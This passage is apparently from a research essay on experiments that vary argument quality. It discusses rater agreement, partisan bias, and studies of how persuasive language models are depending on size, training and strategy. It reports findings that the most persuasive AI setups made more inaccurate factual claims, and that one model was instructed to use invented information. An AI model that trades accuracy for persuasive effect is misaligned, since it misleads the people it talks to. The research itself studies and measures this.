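Suppose two experts each label the same ten messages strong or weak and disagree about two of them. Observed disagreement is 2/10 = 0.2. Together they have given 20 labels, 10 "strong" and 10 "weak". If one label is drawn at random, 10 of the remaining 19 are of the other kind, so the disagreement expected by chance is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

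If the experts again disagree about two messages but both call the other eight strong, observed disagreement is still 0.2, and 18 of the 20 labels are "strong". The chance of drawing two different labels is 2 × (18/20) × (2/19), or about 0.19, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.19, or about −0.06. The experts gave the same label to 80% of the messages in both cases, but in the second case they never agreed that a message was weak, so their labels would not help in choosing a weak version.

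With more than two ratings, the calculation can count a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

### How far raters of arguments agree

Raters can agree quite well on some tasks involving arguments. In *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), people marked the arguments in reviews of scientific papers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.86 on the labels for overlapping passages, and 0.57 when the calculation also included how far the passages overlapped. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), agreement between two graders of school essays ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the aspect of quality.

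Agreement about the quality of arguments on public issues is much lower. When seven of the researchers on Wachsmuth's paper tried the scheme on 20 comments, alpha was no higher than 0.22 for any of the 15 ratings. They discussed the results and rewrote their guidelines, and three of them then rated the main set. Alpha was 0.44 for cogency and 0.51 for overall quality, but these values are for the two raters who agreed most on each, so they overstate the agreement among all three.

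The raters' majority scores are less reliable than they look. At least two of the three raters gave the same score for cogency in 92% of cases, but there were only three possible scores, so this would happen 78% of the time if they chose at random. All three agreed in only 40% of cases.

Asking a simpler question doesn't seem to help. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a study in which Gretz and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.12 on kappa, a similar chance-corrected scale. That is about the same as the agreement among people who compared arguments on single-use plastics for Bamberger and colleagues. Gretz and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

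Alpha alone doesn't show why raters disagree. The guidelines may be vague, the raters may be careless, the arguments may be about equally good, or the raters may value different things in an argument. The experimenter can fix the first two problems by rewriting the guidelines and training the raters, as Wachsmuth and colleagues did. If the arguments are about equally good, the experimenter needs to make the weak version weaker. More training won't settle a disagreement about values, and might only teach the raters to give the answers the trainer prefers.

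Unreliable labels also make the quality effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the better message in each of ten pairs is 6 points more persuasive. If the panel labels two pairs the wrong way round, the measured quality effect averages (8 × 6 − 2 × 6) / 10 = 3.6 points. An experimenter who didn't know about the mistakes would underestimate how much people respond to reasons. If alpha for the labels is near zero, a quality effect near zero is little evidence about whether readers respond to reasons.

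High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their labels are good. A panel of people who all favour gun control might agree closely about which arguments on guns are strong, and all be wrong in the same direction.

### Raters favour their own side

In an experiment published in *Cognition* in 2025, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann found that people's beliefs affected their ratings of arguments about three times as much as argument quality did. According to PsyPost, this was the first of three experiments. The good arguments supported a political claim with statistics or a causal explanation, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The second experiment produced the same pattern whether people gave their beliefs before or after rating the arguments. The ratio would presumably have been larger if the flaws in the bad arguments had been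 subtler.

In their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann tested whether people rate arguments on their own side more highly even when the premises are essentially the same. For each topic, they took sentences supporting and opposing a claim and arranged them into a left-leaning argument and a right-leaning one, with different conclusions. Left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning version higher, so the conclusions must have made the difference. People may sometimes have a respectable reason for favoring their own side's arguments. Someone who supports gun control, for example, may have read that it works, and so find the premises of an argument for it easier to believe. The experiment makes this an unlikely explanation for at least one kind of argument.

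Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, suggest how the bias arises. In their two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. So opponents of a conclusion may judge an argument for it unfairly, but they are also more likely to find its real flaws.

In the second of five experiments in *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), participants named a political issue they cared about deeply and stated their position. They also chose from a list an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about. For each participant, GPT-3 then wrote four one-sentence arguments for their position on each issue and four against it. On the issue they cared about, participants rated the arguments for their position 2.69 points higher in strength, on a seven-point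 scale, than the arguments against it. On the other issue, the gap was 0.46 points.

GPT-3 probably did not just write worse arguments against people's positions. In a separate test, its opposing arguments compared better with human-written ones than its supporting arguments did. The ratings of factual accuracy followed the same pattern, with a gap of 1.22 points on a four-point scale for the important issue and 0.18 for the other. This is a problem for the four-part rating because it suggests that strong feelings about a conclusion affect even how people judge the facts.

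Arguments that people would probably rate as weak can still persuade them. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, GPT-3 wrote a civil paragraph against the participant's position, and people who read it agreed with their own position 0.51 points less, on a seven-point scale, than people who read an unrelated text. When Velez and Liu told the model to attack the participant's position in emotional language, people became more willing to defend the position in public and to make sacrifices for it. In their final experiment, a civil argument made people less willing to defend their position, while a hostile one had no significant effect on their willingness. If the strong and weak versions of an argument differ in hostility, an experimenter could therefore mistake the effect of hostility for the effect of weak reasoning.

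The participants in these experiments were ordinary readers recruited online. People with training in argument analysis may be better at setting their politics aside, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Safeguards for a panel

The most obvious safeguard is to recruit raters from both sides of the issue and report their ratings separately. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents classified social media comments about Covid vaccines. On the most subjective question, what a comment was about, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as the raters did overall (kappa 0.51 in both cases), yet political affiliation significantly affected the raters' answers. The study found no such effect on the more factual question of whether the writer had been vaccinated. Experimenters therefore have to compare the two sides' answers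 directly, because they can differ even when kappa is respectable.

The experiment's design also offers some protection against raters' bias. Both versions argue for the same position, so a rater who adds two points to everything on her own side adds them to both. Suppose supporters of the waiting period rate the strong version 5 and the weak one 3, while opponents rate them 3 and 1. Alpha for these ratings would be low, even though both groups rate the strong version two points higher. The experimenter could therefore ask the panel which version is better supported and calculate alpha for those answers. Reading the versions side by side would also make the difference in evidence easier to see.

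This doesn't help if supporters overlook a flaw that opponents notice, because the two groups would then disagree about the size of the gap. The experimenter could check for this by having every rater judge arguments both for and against the position, with the same flaw in each. A rater who marks down the single-state evidence only when it supports the waiting period is responding to the conclusion. The experimenter could also include a pair like Deans-Browne and Singmann's, with the same sentences under opposite conclusions, and give less weight to raters whose scores for the two are far apart.

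It may also help to hide the conclusion. Raters could see the evidence from the ten states and the claim that a waiting period would prevent suicides, but not the sentence recommending the rule. This would only partly work, because most people would guess which side the evidence comes from. Telling raters to be fair is probably less effective. Velez and Liu asked some participants to ignore their feelings and focus on the truth of each statement. These participants rated the arguments 0.27 points stronger on average than those told not to worry about accuracy. This was a general rise in the ratings, and it was only a tenth of the gap between the two sides.

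If the two halves of the panel still disagree about which version is stronger, the experimenter can drop the pair. This avoids disputed labels, but most of the remaining pairs will have a simple factual difference, such as ten states against one, so the results may not apply to arguments about rights or fairness. On abortion, few pairs might be left. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) recommends keeping such disagreements in the data instead of averaging them away, but concedes that not all disagreement comes from differences in perspective. An experimenter could follow this advice by analysing the results twice, once with each side's labels. If both analyses show a quality effect, the disagreement didn't matter much.

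### The panel's own view of good reasoning

Even a politically balanced panel may share a view of what good reasoning is. Deans-Browne and Singmann counted appeals to tradition as bad arguments. A conservative could reply that a custom's age is some evidence in its favour, because a custom that has lasted for centuries has passed a test that a new policy has not. A believer may regard scripture as a better reason than any study for a view about when life begins. If the panel consists of academics who learned to treat such appeals as fallacies, the experiment measures whether readers reason like academics. Readers who don't would appear less responsive to reasons, even if they were responding to reasons that the panel rejects.

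The objection matters especially for AI because language models already write in the style that these schemes reward. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) used software trained on human ratings to score 13,498 posts from Change My View and the replies to them. Replies by GPT-3.5 and two small open models scored higher on average than human replies for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, by 0.18 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human replies more often referred to other people in the discussion and asked them to justify what they had said. These models are old, and the scores don't show whether they gave better reasons or just wrote more like a textbook example of a good argument.

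A defender of the panel can reply, as with critical questions, that any test needs some standard and that people can at least dispute this one. The experimenter also needn't claim that the standard is universal. A finding such as "Readers moved further when the evidence came from ten states instead of one" is true whatever anyone thinks of tradition, and most people on either side would accept that ten states are better evidence than one. Interviews by Schellens and colleagues support this, since people without training in argumentation gave many of the same reasons for their rankings as a specialist would.

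The reply is convincing when the two arguments differ in evidence, but much less so when they offer different kinds of reason. If the strong version cites a study and the weak one cites a long-standing custom, an experimenter who labels the second "weak" takes a side in a real dispute about what counts as a reason. The experimenter could also ask a second panel of people who take appeals to custom seriously to label the messages. If that panel reverses the labels, the experiment can show which kind of reason moves readers more, but not whether they respond to better reasons.

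## Larger models as a stand-in for better arguments

Some experimenters keep the position fixed and change which language model writes the message. They don't describe this as varying argument quality, but it does vary quality if larger models write better arguments. The larger model's message would then be the strong version and the smaller model's the weak version, and nobody would have to write a bad argument on purpose.

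*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, supports the premise, reporting that larger models tend to be better at understanding, coherence and reasoning, which can make their arguments more convincing. That is plausible, but a message can be convincing without being well argued. Model size can stand in for argument quality only if larger models' messages support the position better and match smaller models' messages in everything else that persuades people.

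### Twenty-four models on ten issues

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models argue for ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million *parameters*, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are not public, so the researchers conservatively assumed that each had 300 billion parameters. They gave the other 22 models the same extra training in following instructions, so that these would differ mainly in size. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, 720 in all. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read a message by an AI, a message by a person or no message, and then gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

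A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. This effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count, so a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), whether from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion.

A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better than this one. The researchers extrapolated the levelling curve and estimated that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more persuasive. They had not preregistered this comparison of curves and had no data for models of those sizes.

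GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters. Based on the study's assignment probabilities, only about 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points.

Model size also left much of the variation between messages unexplained. After the researchers controlled for the issue, the model and its size, the effects of individual messages still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, more than a tenfold increase in size would add. Part of this variation could come from argument quality, since the same model can write both good and bad arguments.

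### Coherent messages for the right side

The researchers looked for features that could explain why larger models persuaded better. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and use of moral and emotional language, but none of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was a *task completion* score, which gave a message one point for each of these:

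- It mostly used correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It was mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argued for the assigned side.

For the preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages and agreed on 96.8% of the ratings. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' final ratings 96% of the time, so they used it to score all the messages. Models with an average score of 2 points or less were not persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores.

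After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. This weakens the case for treating model size as a stand-in for argument quality, because a message that is unreadable or argues for the other side isn't a weak version of the argument.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a large model's messages all argue for the congestion charge and raise support by 8 points. A small model writes equally good messages 80% of the time. Another 10% of its messages are gibberish and move nobody, and the last 10% argue against the charge by mistake and lower support by 8 points. Its average effect is 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 8 = 5.6 points. The 2.4-point difference would look like the effect of better arguments, even though the small model's arguments for the charge are just as good. An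 experimenter could avoid this by reading the messages first and replacing the failures.

Task completion doesn't necessarily explain the whole size effect. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, comes close to claiming that it does in its account of the study, but the researchers are more cautious. They randomised neither size nor task completion, and models that reliably completed the task may also have argued better.

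### Size and training in conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations instead of single messages. This seems to be the study Simon describes, although he gives a lower number of participants. According to the preprint, 76,977 people in the UK took part across three experiments, in which language models tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training.

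| Models compared | Gain in persuasive effect from ten times the computation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Models that the researchers gave the same further training | 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Models with their developers' own further training | 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when they had the same further training, but not when companies had trained them in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be about the same size. An experimenter who compares commercial models therefore can't assume that the largest is the most persuasive or makes the best arguments.

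The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive, using two methods:

- *Imitation.* They trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.
- *Selection.* They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest prediction.

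Among models with public weights, selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect, while imitation added a non-significant 0.26. Selection made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points for companies' own models. Selection is essentially an automated pretest, so O'Keefe's objection applies to it. It picks out whatever is likely to persuade, and the researchers could not conclude that the selected replies gave better reasons.

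The two methods had opposite effects on quality, as measured by factual accuracy. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. Selection lowered the share by 2.2 points and made the models more persuasive. Both changes in accuracy are small, but the result does not suggest that readers were responding to accuracy.

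### More claims and less accuracy

The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy beat the plain instruction by 1.4 points. Two strategies that psychologists and campaigners have recommended, appealing to listeners' moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than the plain instruction.

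Strategies that produced more factual claims were more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

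The claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100 in an automated check. But accuracy fell in several of the cases where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The March version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Among models with the same further training, larger ones were more accurate, but GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

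Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive combination made 16.5 more claims. If the relationship is causal, those claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points, at 0.30 points each. The table implies that inaccurate claims rose from about 1 to between 6 and 7, and accurate ones from about 5 to 15 or 16. Because both increased, the comparison can't show which kind changed people's minds.

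To test whether inaccuracy itself persuades people, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information. This raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and lowered its persuasive effect by 0.7 points, a drop that was not significant. They see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of saying more. But the test was weak because the instruction changed so few claims, and the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments invented far more when allowed to.

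### Limiting AI to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models were 8.2 points more persuasive than the ordinary workers and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers, who raise money or win support through conversation.

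The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They also tested a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' reply length and about their speed. The table compares each persuader with the unlimited AI in the same experiment. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase after coaching.

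| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | 37 | |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |

(The gap to the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points in an analysis that pooled three of the experiments.)

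The limited AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage came from the speed and quantity of its information. Of the comparisons here, this one is the most informative about model size, because the same kinds of model argued for the same positions and still differed by 4.2 points. In the Science study, ten times the computation added 1.6 points.

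However, limiting replies to fifty words may have reduced the quality of the AI's arguments as well as the number of claims, because it left little room to explain where a figure came from or why it applied. People rated the limited AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, although such ratings are a poor guide to quality.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. But the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims may have been more persuasive, or something other than claims may have helped them. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the limited AI in their analysis, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

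They could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both explanations are compatible with people responding to reasons. The number of claims may instead be a cue, as it seems to have been with Petty and Cacioppo's nine arguments, in which case worse claims would have worked just as well.

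The evidence on accuracy fits the last explanation best. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But these findings are stronger evidence against the idea that people respond to truth than against the idea that they respond to apparent evidence.

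Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions last longer when people form them by thinking, so if the AI's long, rapid replies had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as they did. This is only slight evidence that people were thinking about the content, because the human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to measure well.

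The AI's advantage also extended to behaviour. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The experiment used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to describe what donations achieve, so it doesn't show whether a larger model or a better argument would have raised more.

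### How much model and format explain

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuaders with human ones. On average, AI and people were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025, so all of them predate the comparison with debaters.

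The results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers tested whether the model, the format (one message or a conversation) or the topic explained why. None of the three made a significant difference alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation, but this isn't strong evidence that the choice of model matters, because the analysis estimated six coefficients from 12 results and the researchers warn that it may fit chance differences.

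Model and format are also almost impossible to separate in these studies. All the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all those for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, with single messages about health and conversations about politics. After allowing for format and topic, the analysis found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive, relative to people, than GPT-4. This is the opposite of what we would expect if newer and larger models argue better, but with so few studies it is more likely to be an artefact than a real difference between the models.

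Direct tests of format have also had mixed results. In the Science study, a conversation was more persuasive than a static message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used interaction to make people think harder about controversial American issues, but the interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Comparing a large model in conversation with a small model's message would therefore test format as well as size.

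### What else changes with size

These experiments suggest that large and small models differ in several ways, and an experimenter would have to rule these out as causes of a size effect before attributing it to argument quality.

| Feature | Evidence | How to keep it equal |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on task | Larger models more often argued for the assigned side of the assigned issue. | Replace messages that fail. |
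| Fluency | The smallest models wrote some incoherent messages. | Correct the grammar without changing the argument. |
| Length | Word count did not reliably predict persuasion in single messages, but AI replies of human length persuaded less in conversations. | Set the same length and check it. |
| Number of claims | Models and instructions that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. | Ask for the same number and count them. |
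| Accuracy | Larger models were more accurate when their further training was the same, but not reliably otherwise. | Give every model the same facts. |
| Developers' training | Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. | Give every model the same further training. |

Telling a model how long or how persuasive to be won't always be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues had to adjust the limited AI's target length daily because some models kept overshooting it and others undershooting. In a test described in the 2024 survey, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was less able than larger ones to make its language more or less persuasive when told to.

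Making the messages too similar could also remove the difference the experimenter wants to measure. Choosing relevant facts is part of arguing well, and a model that receives a list of facts no longer has to choose them. A clear explanation may also be a better argument for a reader who could not follow a muddled one. If the messages have the same facts, length and number of claims, they differ mainly in how the model connects the evidence to the conclusion. That is close to what argument theorists mean by good support, but the experimenter could vary it more directly by having a single model write strong and weak versions.

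### What a flat curve could mean

If larger models persuade better, the cause may be their better reasons or any of the features in the table. A flattening curve wouldn't show that readers don't notice further improvements in argument, because nobody measured whether the arguments in the scaling study kept improving.

The arguments may well have stopped getting better as models grew. The ten policies were widely debated, and the usual arguments for and against them are all over the internet. A model with 7 billion parameters may reproduce them as well as a much larger one, and 200 words leave little room for anything more original. Readers who are perfectly sensitive to reasons would then respond equally to both models. If the larger models did write better arguments, the flat curve would be evidence that readers didn't respond to the improvement. A third possibility is that a single message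 can move opinions only so far, however good its argument. In the Science study, conversations moved people further than single messages did, so people at least hadn't reached the limit of how far they could change their minds.

An experimenter could distinguish the first two explanations by having trained judges answer critical questions about the messages without knowing which model wrote them. This would be fairly easy for the scaling study, because the researchers have published all 720 messages. If the judges found no difference between the arguments of medium-sized and large models, the flat part of the curve would not show whether readers respond to better arguments. If they found that the large models' arguments were clearly better, it would show that readers did not respond to the improvement, at least in messages of 200 words.

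The judges' ratings could also be compared with the effects of individual messages, which varied more than a tenfold increase in model size could explain. Each message had only about 27 readers on average, too few to rank any two messages reliably, but a relationship might still be visible across all 720. This would test argument quality without relying on model size, but it would still be a correlation, because the better-argued messages might also be better written.

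These experiments also do not show whether the curve remains flat for the models of late 2026. The largest models in the scaling study were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The comparison with expert persuaders included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but its last conversations were in May 2026, and a September follow-up only asked earlier participants for their opinions again. That study also compared AI with people, so it could not show how persuasion changes with model size.

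## What follows when strong arguments persuade more

Experimenters who find a quality effect usually conclude that readers responded to reasons. Their reasoning, written out in full, is:

1. People who respond to reasons change their minds more when the reasons are better.
2. The strong version gives better reasons than the weak version.
3. The two versions differ in nothing else.
4. The strong version persuaded people more.
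5. Therefore, people responded to reasons.

If a strong version of an argument persuades more than a weak one, that doesn't show that people respond to reasons unless the versions differ in nothing else. Drawing that conclusion anyway is like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when a street-cleaning lorry may have just gone past. If the strong version is also longer, people who respond to length will change their minds more after reading it, as will people who respond to reasons.

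If the strong and weak versions differ only in the quality of their reasons, a larger change of opinion among readers of the strong version shows that they responded to reasons. Readers were assigned to versions at random, so apart from luck, only the better reasons could have produced the difference. A change of mind that would have been smaller with worse reasons is, by definition, reason-responsive. Critical questions and fact-checks can show that the strong version has better reasons, but not that the two versions are otherwise the same.

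No pair of messages can literally meet this condition, because two texts that give different reasons contain different words. The experimenter needs only that differences other than the reasons don't affect readers' opinions.

### Other differences between the versions

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, call such differences confounding features. They discuss an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Candidates with a military background tended to get warmer ratings. Biographies with and without military service can also differ in the candidate's education and family, and in their length and detail, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of military service.

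Asking a language model to write the texts does not automatically solve the problem. Imai and Nakamura explain that a model learns which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one feature can also change others that usually accompany it. In ordinary writing, good evidence tends to come with precise figures, named sources and an assured tone, so a model asked for good evidence will probably supply them all.

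*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) gives models a separate instruction for each persuasion strategy. The one for argument quality tells the model to use sound, well-structured arguments with evidence so as to "appear more convincing". A model that follows it may change its logic, layout, amount of evidence and tone at once. This is fine if the goal is to persuade people, but an experimenter could learn little about the effect of reasons from a strong version written this way.

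Confounding features can also hide the effect of argument quality. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) analysed 1,251 responses from an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and human writers argued for the same claims and were about equally persuasive. Claude's arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary and used more moral language. If a strong version of an argument is also harder to read, the difficulty could reduce support for it as much as its better reasons increase it.

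Experimenters can measure many of these features. For reading difficulty, Carrasco-Farré used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

If the strong version averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 11. If the weak version averages 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, its grade level is about 7. The two messages could have the same number of words and still differ by about four years of schooling.

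Tone and persuasion techniques are harder to measure. *Spontaneous Persuasion* used a language model to label techniques such as framing and appeals to logic, after two people had labelled a sample. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 overall but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so they probably agreed less about the rare techniques. An experimenter could use the same method to check that the strong version doesn't contain more flattery or framing than the weak one, but should not rely much on the counts for rare techniques.

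### Matching messages written by AI

Language models make it much easier to match strong and weak messages closely. Petty and his colleagues had one strong and one weak recording. An experimenter can now have a model write two hundred messages of each kind, measure their length, number of claims, reading grade and confidence, and keep the pairs that match best. This avoids the circularity of a pretest because the experimenter chooses the pairs without looking at readers' reactions.

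The experimenter can also vary a feature separately from argument quality instead of matching it across messages. For tone, this requires four messages, with confident and hesitant versions of both the strong and the weak argument. Suppose the strong argument has a persuasive effect of 7 points when confident and 5 when hesitant, and the weak argument has effects of 4 and 2. The strong argument is then 3 points more persuasive in either tone, so differences in confidence can't explain its advantage.

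Another method is to have the model rewrite the strong version as a weak one, changing only the evidence. *RATE* (2024) tests how reliable such rewriting is. It concerns reward models, which developers use to score texts in training, but the problem is the same. When a language model rewrote texts to change one attribute, such as how positive they were, it also made unintended changes to grammar and tone. The researchers detected this by having the model rewrite the texts again to undo the change. The reward scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they didn't.

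The same check would work with readers. Suppose the original strong version has an effect of 6 points, the weak rewrite has an effect of 3, and a second rewrite that restores the evidence has an effect of 5. Rewriting seems to have reduced the effect by a point. Comparing the two rewrites gives a quality effect of 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is fairer than 6 − 3 = 3 because the model rewrote both messages. People should still read the rewrites to check that the second one restored the evidence. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also recommends human checks on whether a model changed only what it was supposed to change.

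Imai and Nakamura propose a statistical solution. An open model writes the texts, and they record its internal numerical representation of each one. A second program uses these representations to estimate which other features affect readers' responses and to adjust for them. In simulations with candidate biographies, this method was more accurate than existing ones.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of one feature of a text only if that feature can change while the confounding features stay the same, a condition Imai and Nakamura call separability. A writer can add military service to a candidate's biography without changing the candidate's education. It is less clear that a writer can improve the evidence for a congestion charge without making it more specific, since evidence from thirty named cities is better partly because it is more specific. No statistical method can separate two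 features that always change together, so the experimenter has to decide whether specificity is part of argument quality and report that decision with the result.

### An average over many readers

Even a perfectly matched pair of arguments shows only that some readers responded to reasons, since a few readers who moved a long way can produce an entire 3-point quality effect. The average can also hide readers who moved less with the strong version. Suppose 60% of readers moved 10 points further with the strong version and 40% moved 7.5 points less, perhaps because a good case against their view made them argue back harder. The quality effect is then 6 − 3 = 3 points.

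A 3-point average effect on a scale from 0 to 100 means that at least 3% of readers responded to the difference between the two versions, because nobody's opinion can differ by more than 100 points between them. If we can safely assume that no reader's opinion would differ by more than 20 points, the minimum rises to 3/20, or 15%. Most readers may still not have responded, so "readers responded to reasons" is a generous summary of the effect.

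The experimenter could give each person messages on a dozen issues, choosing at random whether each message is strong or weak. The difference between a person's average responses to the two kinds is a rough estimate of that person's quality effect. These estimates would be too noisy for conclusions about individuals, but with enough people they could show whether a few readers account for most of the effect. The experimenter could also compare groups chosen in advance, such as supporters and opponents. Hölbling and colleagues similarly caution that the near-zero average difference in their comparison of AI and human persuaders did not rule out real differences in particular contexts or groups.

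### What the weak version's three points show

In the invented congestion-charge experiment, the weak version raised support by 3 points and the strong version by 6. At least three explanations fit these figures equally well, so the experiment does not show that reasons produced only the extra 3 points, though that was the natural reading.

| Explanation | Effect of tone and assertion | Added by the weak arguments | Added by the strong arguments |
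|---|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore weak arguments | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Readers give weak arguments some weight | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Weak arguments put readers off | 5 | −2 | 1 |

If readers give weak arguments some weight, the whole effect of both the strong and weak versions comes from readers responding to reasons. Giving weak arguments some weight can be reasonable. A neighbouring mayor who supports a congestion charge has probably seen advice about it, so the mayor's support is slight evidence for the charge. But readers who give that support half as much weight as they give to measured falls in traffic are probably giving it too much, which means they respond to reasons without judging them well.

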